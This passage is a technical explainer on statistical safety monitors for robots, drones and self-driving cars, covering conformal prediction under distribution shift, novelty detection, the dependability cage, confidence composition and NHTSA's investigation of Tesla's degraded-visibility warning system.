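The second experiment uses a Franka robot arm in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator. The arm picks up a 3 cm cube, presents it to a human inspector at moderate speed and puts it down at a target. In the calibration runs, the cube starts at a random point in a square that spans 40 to 60 cm from the arm's base along each of two axes. In the test runs, the square is 1 cm farther from the base along both axes.

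The old and new squares overlap by 19 × 19 cm, or 361 of 400 cm². The total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is therefore 39/400, or about 0.098. Zhao and colleagues estimated a distance between the score distributions of only 0.051 with the direct method and 0.076 with the indirect methods.

The scores can shift less than the runs because calculating a score discards information. For example, a cube that starts at 45 cm and one that starts at 61 cm may lead to the same forecasting error, so the scores don't reflect the different starting positions. The calculation can't create a shift, since it gives identical results for identical distributions. More generally, the shift in the scores is never larger than the shift in the runs, a result known as the data processing inequality.

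With 1,500 calibration runs and $\epsilon = 0.051$, the direct method's bound moves from the 1,201st to the 1,278th smallest error. The indirect methods all exceeded the required 80% coverage. For the direct method, the paper again plots histograms without giving numbers. The test is mild, because a shift of 0.051 could lower the uncorrected coverage to 74.9% at worst.

Almost a tenth of the new starting positions lie outside the old square, so the calibration data contain no runs from them. Total variation can handle this because it counts all such runs as possible failures. If the square had moved by 3 cm instead of 1 cm, the total variation distance between the old and new starting distributions would have been about 0.28, and that distance alone could not have justified a finite bound at $\delta = 0.2$.

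Zhao and colleagues also excluded runs in which the arm failed to grasp the cube properly, keeping only those in which the cube ended up less than 0.3 m from the target. To meet the requirement, the cube must come within 0.2 m of the target at some point in the run, so they removed the clearest failures from the data on which they tested a failure predictor. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs with a successful grasp. The equivalent for a car would be to leave out drives on which the detector lost the vehicle ahead.

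### Drones that fly slightly slower

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of drones. Its formulas can also refer to the connections between drones, for example to require that a drone can always reach the ground station quickly through its neighbours. In the simulator, the drones fly between obstacles at a reference speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs.

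Although this is a reduction of less than 2%, the estimated shift for a requirement on a single drone was 0.172, or 86% of the permitted $\delta$ of 0.2. The monitor forecasts 70 steps ahead, and a slower drone probably falls further behind the forecast with each step. The correction moved the bound from the 401st to the 487th smallest error among 500 calibration runs, and coverage then centred above 80%. For the requirement that included communication, the estimated shift was 0.140 with five drones, 0.077 with seven and 0.145 with ten. The uncorrected method fell short of the target with five drones.

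A further test with $\delta = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.217$ compared three types of neural network as the forecaster. The corrected bound held in 78, 69 and 87 of 100 test runs. The target was 70, and a shortfall of one run is well within chance. The 87 came from the least accurate network, whose larger error bound made the robustness estimates too conservative to be of much use.

One of the indirect methods took an average of 3.1 s to evaluate a run with five drones and 7.8 s with ten, because it has to search for the worst state within each error bound. That would be far too slow in traffic. The direct method took less than 0.1 s in both cases.

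*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction to plan a path among other moving agents. It reports that the safety guarantee held under several types of distribution shift, including in a simulator.

### Estimating $\epsilon$

For both the arm and the drones, Zhao and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ in four steps:

1. Collect runs under both the calibration and the test conditions (800 of each for the arm).
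2. Compute the nonconformity score of every run.
3. Fit a smooth density to each set of scores, using a method called kernel density estimation.
4. Calculate the total variation distance between the two densities, and take the largest value if several scores are in use.

The second step requires the true outcome of every deployment run, since the score compares the forecast with that outcome. Engineers who have 800 such runs hardly need the correction, because they could use the runs as calibration data for ordinary conformal prediction, which would need no $\epsilon$ and would usually give a smaller bound.

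The estimate is also uncertain. It can be too low because smoothing hides real differences between the distributions, or too high because of random variation in the samples. If the true shift is 0.18 and the estimate is 0.142, the guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 76.2%. The published experiments report no margin of error for $\epsilon$, and they used many of the same runs to estimate it and to test the coverage. For the arm, 800 of the 934 runs under the new conditions went into the estimate, and each test used 200.

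Zhao and colleagues say that they estimate $\epsilon$ only to check their method, and that in practice it is a tuning parameter, like the safety factors in robust control. This is reasonable, but it makes the 80% guarantee depend on an engineer's judgement about the shift. Using the formula to show how the guarantee follows from that judgement is still better than assuming no shift.

### A camera's first snowfall

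Suppose engineers have calibrated a camera-based gap monitor on 999 drives in dry weather, with $\delta = 0.1$. Its error bound is the 900th smallest error. When snow falls for the first time, they have no snowy drives to estimate $\epsilon$ from. If they assume 0.05, the bound becomes the 950th smallest error, but if the true shift is 0.15, that bound could still fail on 20% of drives. If they assume 0.1 or more, the method gives no finite bound.

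If snow falls on 3% of drives in a year and the other drives are unchanged, the shift has a known limit even without any data from snow. The distribution for the whole year is within 0.03 of the dry one, however badly the camera performs in snow. Using the 930th smallest error would restore the 90% guarantee for the year as a whole, but the bound could still fail on every snowy drive.

Measurements on real images suggest that shifts of this kind are large. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) study the confidence threshold below which a camera detector discards its detections. They use conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average loss instead of the probability of an error. Here the loss is the share of objects in an image that the detector misses, and the limit on its average is 20%.

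On the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A distribution shift can raise an average loss between 0 and 1 by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so the distance between clear days and the worst night conditions was at least about 0.16. A shift that large in the scores of a monitor with $\delta = 0.1$ would rule out any finite bound.

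Calibrating separately for each type of weather solved the problem of missed objects. On a smaller set of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector then missed about 19% of objects in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, however, keeping to the limit meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector also never found 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold, so no calibration could have met a limit of 10%. This approach needs labelled images of each condition, which cannot be collected until that condition occurs, and the car has to identify which condition it is in.

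The size of a shift depends on the forecasting model as well as the weather. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) examines nearly 50,000 recorded paths from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A model forecasts each road user's position for 6 s by assuming constant speed and direction, so it cannot predict a turn. A route with more turns than the calibration drives would therefore probably produce larger errors, even in the same weather.

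The calibration and test paths in this experiment came from random splits of the same data, so there was no distribution shift to correct. Even so, the error bounds grew from about 1 m after 0.5 s to about 27 m after 6 s, which is too wide to help keep a safe gap.

Enlarging the bound also affects how the car drives. In the controller from *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes over whenever the worst-case robustness is negative. With a large $\epsilon$, it would be negative most of the time, so the override would rarely release control. The paper describes the correction by robust conformal prediction as suitable for moderate shifts.

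### Reweighting the calibration data

If the calibration data include a few snowy drives, engineers can give these more weight. The weight of each case is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability density in deployment divided by its density in calibration. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration drives were in snow, but half of the deployment drives will be:

| | Share in calibration | Share in deployment | Weight per drive | Total weight |
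|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dry drives | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 50 |
| 10 snowy drives | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50 |

The error bound is now the smallest error at which the weights of all errors up to that size add up to 90% of the total. If every snowy drive had a larger error than every dry one, the bound would be the eighth smallest of the ten snowy errors. Without the weights, it would be the smallest snowy error, which most snowy drives would exceed.

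The bound now depends mainly on ten drives. A common measure of the resulting loss of information is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 36, so the 100 weighted drives are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to STL formulas that classify recorded paths, for example as normal or anomalous. The output is a set of plausible labels, not a margin in metres. With exact weights, the standard form of the method guarantees the chosen coverage under two conditions.

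One condition is overlap, which means that every type of case that occurs in deployment must also be possible in calibration. If no calibration drives were snowy, computing the weight for snow would require dividing by zero. The robot-arm experiment would also fail this condition, because some of the new starting positions lie outside the old range.

The other condition is that only the mix of cases changes, while the relation between a case and its correct label stays the same. This holds in Wang and colleagues' experiments because the STL formula determines the label from the path. It is less certain with camera data. If engineers weighted drives by speed and traffic density, snow could still make the detector's errors larger at the same speed and density, and the weights would not correct for that.

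The exact weights are unknown in practice, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from a limited set of deployment data by comparing how close each path is to its nearest neighbours in the two datasets. They also cap extreme weights to keep the result stable. Both steps make the guarantee approximate. Their formula also omits the weight of the new case, which corresponds to the "+1" in the ordinary conformal formula. In the snow example, including that weight for a new snowy drive would move the bound from the eighth to the ninth snowy error.

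Wang and colleagues tested the method on ship trajectories and on a simulated robot that places a block in a basket. The weighted and unweighted versions gave almost the same results. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because they had already retrained the classifier on deployment data, which brought the two score distributions closer together. The experiments therefore support retraining but provide little evidence that the weights alone can restore a guarantee after a large shift.

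The car can record images of snow without knowing the true gaps in them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to correct the guarantee using such unlabelled data. In one of its settings with artificial snow, coverage ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the method. Unlabelled images may therefore help, but they show only how the input has changed, so engineers still have to assume something about how the errors change with it.

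### Adjusting the bound while driving

Adaptive conformal methods do without an estimate of the shift. After each prediction, the monitor checks whether the true value was within the bound and adjusts the failure probability for the next one:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \lambda(\delta - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, a failure lowers $\delta_t$ from 0.1 to 0.082, which makes the next bound larger. Each success raises $\delta_t$ by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one failure. Six failures in a row would push $\delta_t$ below zero, and the bound would become infinite until enough predictions had succeeded.

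As *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out, the resulting guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. Over $T$ predictions, the share of failures differs from $\delta$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\delta_1,\, 1-\delta_1) + \lambda}{\lambda T},$$

where $\delta_1$ is the starting value. In the example this is 0.046 after 1,000 predictions, or 50 s at 20 predictions a second, so between 5.4% and 14.6% of the bounds will have failed by then.

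This is an average over time and gives no assurance for any particular moment. Failures will tend to come just after conditions change, such as in the first seconds of a snow shower. A larger $\lambda$ shortens this period but makes the bound less stable. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) describes a remedy from the statistical literature, which is to run several values of $\lambda$ in parallel and continually pick the best one.

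*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines fixed and adaptive bounds. Its planner relies on calibration data until a statistical test indicates that conditions have changed, and then switches to an adaptive rule. After the switch, the guarantee holds only on average over time.

These papers use the adaptive rule to plan paths around moving obstacles or to control a machine. The rule suits forecasts well because a forecast of where the car ahead will be in 2 s can be checked 2 s later. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) likewise assumes that the true output becomes known after a delay, for example at the next step.

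A camera's distance error is different because the true gap may never become known. Suppose snow makes the camera overstate every gap by 2 m. The monitor forecasts a gap of 12 m, and 2 s later the camera reports 12 m, although the true gap is 10 m. The forecast appears correct, so the rule records a success and makes the next bound slightly smaller. To detect the error, the monitor would need a second measurement that snow does not affect in the same way.

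## Detecting that the input is unfamiliar

Even when the true gaps are unknown, as in a camera's first snowfall, a monitor can check whether the new images look different from the training and calibration images. This is called novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection. It warns that the safety margin, and any guarantee attached to it, may no longer be valid, but it doesn't correct the error bound for the shift.

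In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built a detector of unfamiliar inputs for an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. The car, travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, approaches a stopped vehicle about 100 m ahead. One neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and another uses that distance and the car's speed to control the brakes. In the light rain used for training, the distance estimates were off by about half a metre on average.

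### Scoring how unusual an image is

Cai and Koutsoukos tried two nonconformity scores. The first uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score. Their version adds randomness to the compressed numbers, so rebuilding the same image several times can produce several scores.

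The other score comes from a one-class network, which learns to map every training image close to a fixed central point. The score of a new image is its squared distance from that point.

A score of 300 means little by itself, so the detector compares it with the scores of 2,040 calibration images from the same light rain:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one}}{\text{number of calibration scores}}$$

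If 102 calibration images have a score of 300 or more, this p-value is 0.05. About 1% of frames from familiar conditions should have a p-value below 0.01, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. In heavy rain, most p-values should be close to zero.

### Why one frame is not enough

If the detector raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.01, then at 10 frames a second it would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average, or 180 in half an hour. Successive frames are similar, so the false alarms would tend to come in bursts, but the average would be the same.

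Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms only up to a point, because even in familiar conditions, about one frame in 2,041 will score higher than all 2,040 calibration images. At the experiment's 20 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every 102 seconds.

The detector therefore combines many p-values. It converts each one into a factor $\theta p^{\theta-1}$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors. With $\theta = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. The product is 0.03 for ten p-values of 0.5 and almost 10 million for ten of 0.01. To avoid choosing $\theta$, the detector averages the product over all values between 0 and 1. The result is called a martingale because it has no tendency to grow on familiar data with independent p-values.

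The two scores provide the p-values in different ways:

- The autoencoder rebuilds the current image $N$ times, which gives $N$ p-values per frame. The detector adds the logarithm of their martingale to a running total, subtracts a constant at every frame and never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, so a brief oddity fades while a lasting one builds up.
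- The one-class network gives a single p-value per frame. The detector combines those of the last $N$ frames and raises an alarm when the martingale is large enough.

The final alarms have no guaranteed false-alarm rate because the p-values are not independent. If they were, the probability that a martingale would ever exceed 100 on familiar data would be at most 1%. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are not independent, and rebuilding one image ten times does not produce ten independent pieces of evidence either. On one ordinary drive, for example, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values dropped until the car had passed it. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for values that would keep the average delay below 25 frames.

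### Rain and painted lines

In the main test, the rain grew heavier during each drive. It stayed within the training range in 108 drives and exceeded it in 92. For each $N$, the table shows the fastest setting among those with the fewest false alarms.

| Score | $N$ | Drives with a false alarm | Missed shifts | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s |
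| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s |
| One-class | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 1.04 s |
| One-class | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s |
| One-class | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s |

A car travelling at 95 km/h covers roughly 18 to 28 m during these delays. The one-class score is also much faster to compute, at about 2 ms per frame. Rebuilding each image 20 times takes 75 ms, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 ms.

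The false-alarm results cover very little driving. The paper's example drive lasts 7 s, and 108 drives of that length add up to less than 13 minutes. The paper also doesn't mention using separate drives to choose the thresholds, so results on new drives may be somewhat worse.

In one of the drives with heavy rain, the distance error grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped vehicle. Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each simulation at the alarm, so it is unclear how many of the other 91 drives would have ended in a collision, or whether the alarms came early enough to prevent one.

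Cai and Koutsoukos ran a second test on a network that steers directly from camera images, with black lines painted on the road to lead it off course. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. They leave open whether one could tell from the images alone which lines would cause a crash.

### Scoring short clips

Some faults cannot be seen in a single frame. If a camera freezes on a normal image, every frame looks familiar, and a still picture of a skidding car may look like one of a car in a bend. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores clips of 16 frames. It changes each clip at random, for instance by shuffling the frames, reversing them or doubling the speed, and a neural network predicts which change was made. The network learned this task on familiar clips, so a large error suggests that the clip is unfamiliar.

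The program repeats this 20 times per clip and combines the 20 p-values into one by Fisher's method, a standard statistical formula. For example, two independent p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056.

Kaur and colleagues also retested the autoencoder detector from 2020. The table shows how often each method ranked a random unfamiliar clip as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

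| Condition | Autoencoder detector | CODiT |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53.2% | 96.7% |
| Night | 50.9% | 98.9% |

The autoencoder's poor results are surprising after its success in rain. One possible reason is that fog and darkness remove detail, which makes an image easier to rebuild. The data also differed, because Kaur and colleagues used image-editing software to add the weather to simulated clear-day recordings.

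CODiT guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate for a single clip. Extending this guarantee to a whole drive would require new calibration data for every clip, which is impractical, so Kaur and colleagues reuse a fixed set. In a test on recordings of real cars, the average false-alarm rate still matched the chosen limit.

### The dependability cage

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond to it safely. Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have been developing an architecture for this, the dependability cage, since 2018. The latest account is by Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, published in April 2026. It pairs two monitors:

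| | Function monitor | Anomaly monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | object lists from several neural networks; the car's speed and steering angle | camera images |
| Check | do the lists agree about objects near the car? | does the scene resemble the training data? |
| Planned response | leave out the network that disagrees with the majority | switch to lidar software without neural networks |

The function monitor uses speed, steering angle and braking distance to calculate a safe zone around the car, and ignores objects outside it. Within the zone, it compares each object's class, distance and size, using tolerances from a hazard analysis. The anomaly monitor uses a novelty score like those above. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) proposed an autoencoder for this role.

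The fallback software groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If that is not enough, the car can make an emergency stop or a remote operator can take over. An earlier version in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) had only the function monitor and could choose among five driving modes, from unrestricted autonomous driving to an emergency stop. Every alarm also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the networks.

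In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) tested the function monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car, with the car and all objects stationary. The monitor correctly reported an inconsistency when only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy inside the safe zone. It correctly reported none when the dummy was outside the zone, or when both sensors detected a traffic light. By design, the monitor also treats two empty detection lists as consistent, so it would not notice a pedestrian whom both networks missed.

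The 2026 tests used a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. To test the function monitor, the researchers put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks there is no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which network was wrong.

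In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The training data contained no pedestrians in this posture, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This is an improvement only if the rest of the driving software stops the car for the person, because the monitor no longer will. The test does not show whether the network would recognise someone else lying in a different position.

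Aslam and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative. They report no false-alarm or detection rates and have not yet validated the switch to the fallback software.

### Combining the assumptions behind a proof

A proof that a car is safe usually depends on several assumptions, for example about its starting position, its response to the brakes and the size of the sensor errors. Li and colleagues count a condition as an assumption only if observation could show it to be false. One such condition is that the input is familiar, which a novelty detector can test.

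Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine monitors for the separate assumptions into one probability that the proof applies. Their method has three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and write them as a formula, such as "$A_1$ and $A_2$".
2. Build a monitor that estimates the probability of each assumption, and calibrate it on recorded data. When it reports 0.8, the assumption should hold in about 80% of such cases.
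3. Combine the estimates according to the formula. For "and", the simplest rule is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

For the result to be a good estimate of the probability that the system is safe, three conditions must hold:

- The model used in the proof covers nearly all safe behaviour of the real system. A run outside the model is safe with a probability of at most $e_1$.
- Breaking the assumptions usually leads to failure. A run within the model that breaks them is safe with a probability of at most $e_2$.
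- The combined probability matches how often the assumptions really hold, with an average error of at most $e_3$.

The average error is then at most $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$. If the aim is only to avoid overstating safety, the first two conditions are unnecessary. It is enough that the assumptions provably imply safety and that the combined monitor rarely overstates the probability that those assumptions hold.

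Multiplication requires further conditions. The main one is that the two assumptions are independent once the combined probability is known. Each monitor must also contain all relevant information about its own assumption, and knowing the combined value must not make the individual estimates more variable. If the two monitors' largest calibration errors are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the average error of the product is then at most

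$$\max\left\{4c_1c_2,\; \sqrt{\text{Var}(M_1)\,\text{Var}(M_2)} + c_1 + c_2 + c_1c_2\right\},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the monitors' outputs. If both errors are 0.05 and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, this is about 0.14. Ruchkin and colleagues prove the bound only for two assumptions.

In traffic, independence is doubtful because fog can break several assumptions at once. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If safety requires both, multiplying their probabilities gives 81% instead of the true 90%, which is too cautious. If either one is enough, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 99% instead of 90%, which overestimates safety, so shared causes are most dangerous where engineers rely on redundancy.

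Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table shows how well each estimate matched the actual frequency of safe outcomes. The second number in each cell is the largest overstatement across ten probability ranges.

| Estimate | Hill-climbing car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
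| Monitor for one assumption | 0.29; 0.46 | 0.11; 0.32 |
| Monitor for the other | 0.24; 0.44 | 0.24; 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.13; 0.18 | 0.11; 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.22; 0.47 | 0.19; 0.42 |

The product had the smallest errors, though for the underwater vehicle its average error was only slightly smaller than the better single monitor's. It still overstated the probability of safety by up to 18 percentage points, which would be a large error for a car carrying passengers.

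### An unfamiliar image that perception handles well

On a clear day after the first snow, a camera may still estimate the gap to the vehicle ahead to within half a metre because the vehicle stands out sharply against the snow. A novelty detector could still raise an alarm because the images are unlike its calibration data. The dependability cage would then switch from perception software that works well to simpler software that may work less well. In confidence composition, the second condition would fail because the car often remains safe even when the assumption of familiar input does not hold, so the combined probability would be too low.

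*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can still classify unfamiliar images correctly. The network it tested, which classifies small photographs, was correct on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of extremely brightened ones. A detector that rejected all moderately brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

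The opposite error, accepting a familiar image that the network gets wrong, is more dangerous. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, in 54 test scenarios. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed even more when the unfamiliar images differed in blur or brightness. These tests used image classification, so the percentages may not apply to driving, but a car's perception network can also make errors on an ordinary-looking street. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers landing aircraft by camera, repeats the conclusion that novelty is at best a rough guide to error.

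One alternative is to train the monitor on failures instead of familiar images. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. They simulate many combinations of weather, time of day and skid marks, record when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and train a monitor to predict these failures from the conditions. The monitor doesn't need the camera image, so glare on the lens cannot affect it. Snow would raise an alarm only if the aircraft had strayed in simulated snow. However, engineers have to think of every relevant condition and be able to measure it during operation.

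### A familiar-looking scene with different drivers

A car may reach an ordinary junction in dry weather where local drivers pull out into much shorter gaps than those in the calibration data. Every image looks familiar, so the p-values don't reveal the difference. The camera and lidar agree, correctly, on where the other vehicles are, so the function monitor detects no fault, even though the forecast of what those vehicles will do next is wrong. Confidence composition would help only if the engineers had included an assumption about other drivers and built a monitor for it.

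A detector that scores clips might detect the unusual movements, but only once they have begun. Some changes may not be visible in the image. Black ice, for example, can reduce the tyres' grip without changing the image, whereas the rain in Cai and Koutsoukos's test changed the image but not the grip.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) monitor the safety requirement itself in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. Their monitor forecasts the requirement's robustness over the next five steps and uses adaptive conformal prediction to adjust its error bound during the drive. Engineers can also use the worst forecasts to train additional forecasting models, from which the monitor selects the one that best fits the current situation.

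They tested this on a simulated race car. The training runs had one other vehicle on the track, and the test runs had up to five. With five other vehicles, forecasts without an error bound predicted 82% of violations, ordinary conformal prediction raised this to 90%, and the full method did better than both. The test is similar to the junction example, but the extra vehicles were visible in the car's input, so a novelty detector might have noticed them too.

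Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of all vehicles. If the positions were estimated from camera data instead, the monitor would miss a constant distance error in snow, as would the other adaptive methods. A novelty detector might at least flag the snow as unfamiliar.

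## Tesla's detection of degraded camera visibility and the federal investigation

Tesla sells cars with a monitor that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs their cameras. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Because FSD relies only on cameras, a warning about poor visibility may be the driver's only sign that the software can no longer detect the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether drivers get that warning in time, or at all.

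### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four FSD crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot counteract, such as airborne dust or a blinding light. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, since the car has wipers and headlights.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA replaced the evaluation with an engineering analysis, EA26002. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes such an analysis as often the last step before a recall. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured, and six more incidents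 that may be related.

The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, 71-year-old Johna Story had got out of her car in sun glare to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. A Tesla Model Y with FSD switched on hit her at high speed. Her family and Tesla settled their lawsuit in 2026 without disclosing the terms.

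In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the car did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that relied on FSD's output would have been unable to compute the following distance to that vehicle.

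The public documents do not give enough information to calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes. They omit the number of times the monitor warned a driver correctly and the number of miles Tesla's cars have driven with FSD, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

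NHTSA has changed its description of the alleged defect since 2024. Its first letter described a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, describes a failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The investigation is therefore now mainly about this monitor, although NHTSA is still asking how well FSD itself performs in fog and glare.

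### What is known about the monitor

Tesla developed the degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. The July letter names two versions or components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asks for their training data, classification thresholds and counts of correct and false detections, which suggests they are trained classifiers that report a degraded state when a confidence value crosses a threshold. The letter also mentions scene tags for fog, glare and dust, so the monitor probably learned from labelled examples of bad visibility rather than using a general novelty score.

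The public documents do not give the threshold or explain what the confidence value measures. The value might be the chance that a camera is obstructed, or the distance at which the software can still recognise a car. A distance would be much easier to turn into a safe speed.

In its owner's manual, *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, Tesla explains that the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded, and that self-driving features may then be unavailable. Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* reports that a Cybertruck owner in a snowstorm received a warning that several cameras were obstructed, with advice to clean them or wait until their view cleared. The owner pointed out that he could see this for himself. A warning is more useful when the cameras have a worse view than the driver, because the driver then has no other reason to suspect a problem.

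NHTSA distinguishes between visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver does not receive, so the car may detect a problem without alerting the driver. NHTSA has also asked which conditions make FSD hand over control and which ones it detects but continues to drive through.

Tesla wants to keep most of the details secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asks for permanent confidentiality, arguing that competitors could use the information to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

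### No detection, late detection and a warning that does not work

Suppose visibility drops at time $t_0$, the monitor detects this at $t_d$, the driver receives an alert at $t_a$ and the car would hit something at $t_c$. The driver then has

$$t_c - t_a = (t_c - t_0) - (t_d - t_0) - (t_a - t_d)$$

to respond. If a car enters a dust cloud 6 s before a collision, and the monitor takes 3.5 s to detect the dust and another 0.5 s to issue the alert, the driver has 2 s. The same delays would be harmless if the obstacle were 20 s away.

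If the driver needs a time $T$ to avoid the collision, the robustness of the requirement "warn the driver in time" is

$$\rho = (t_c - t_a) - T.$$

With 2 s available and 3.4 s needed, the difference is −1.4 s. Engineers can compute it after a crash, but the car cannot compute it while driving, because $t_c$ is unknown if the car has not detected the obstacle. Engineers can therefore only aim to keep the monitor's own delays short.

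A crash can happen even with a monitor on board for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Failure | What the car's records would show | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | no degraded state before the crash | better training data, a lower threshold, another type of sensor |
| Late detection | a degraded state only in the last seconds | faster detection, a lower speed when visibility is doubtful |
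| Ineffective warning | an alert in good time but no response from the driver | a clearer alert, sound, automatic slowing |

In its published findings, NHTSA combines the first two rows with "and/or" and does not state how many crashes belong to each. The agency has asked Tesla for the number and type of visibility alerts for every crash, and the time between the last alert and the impact. These figures would show which row most of the crashes belong in, but Tesla's answers are not public.

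The monitor could plausibly miss degraded visibility completely because it appears to depend on the cameras it is checking, so the same fault can impair both. Dust may lower the contrast of the whole image so gradually that no single frame looks abnormal. The monitor could also be working as designed but with too high a threshold. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

### Two seconds at 30 m/s

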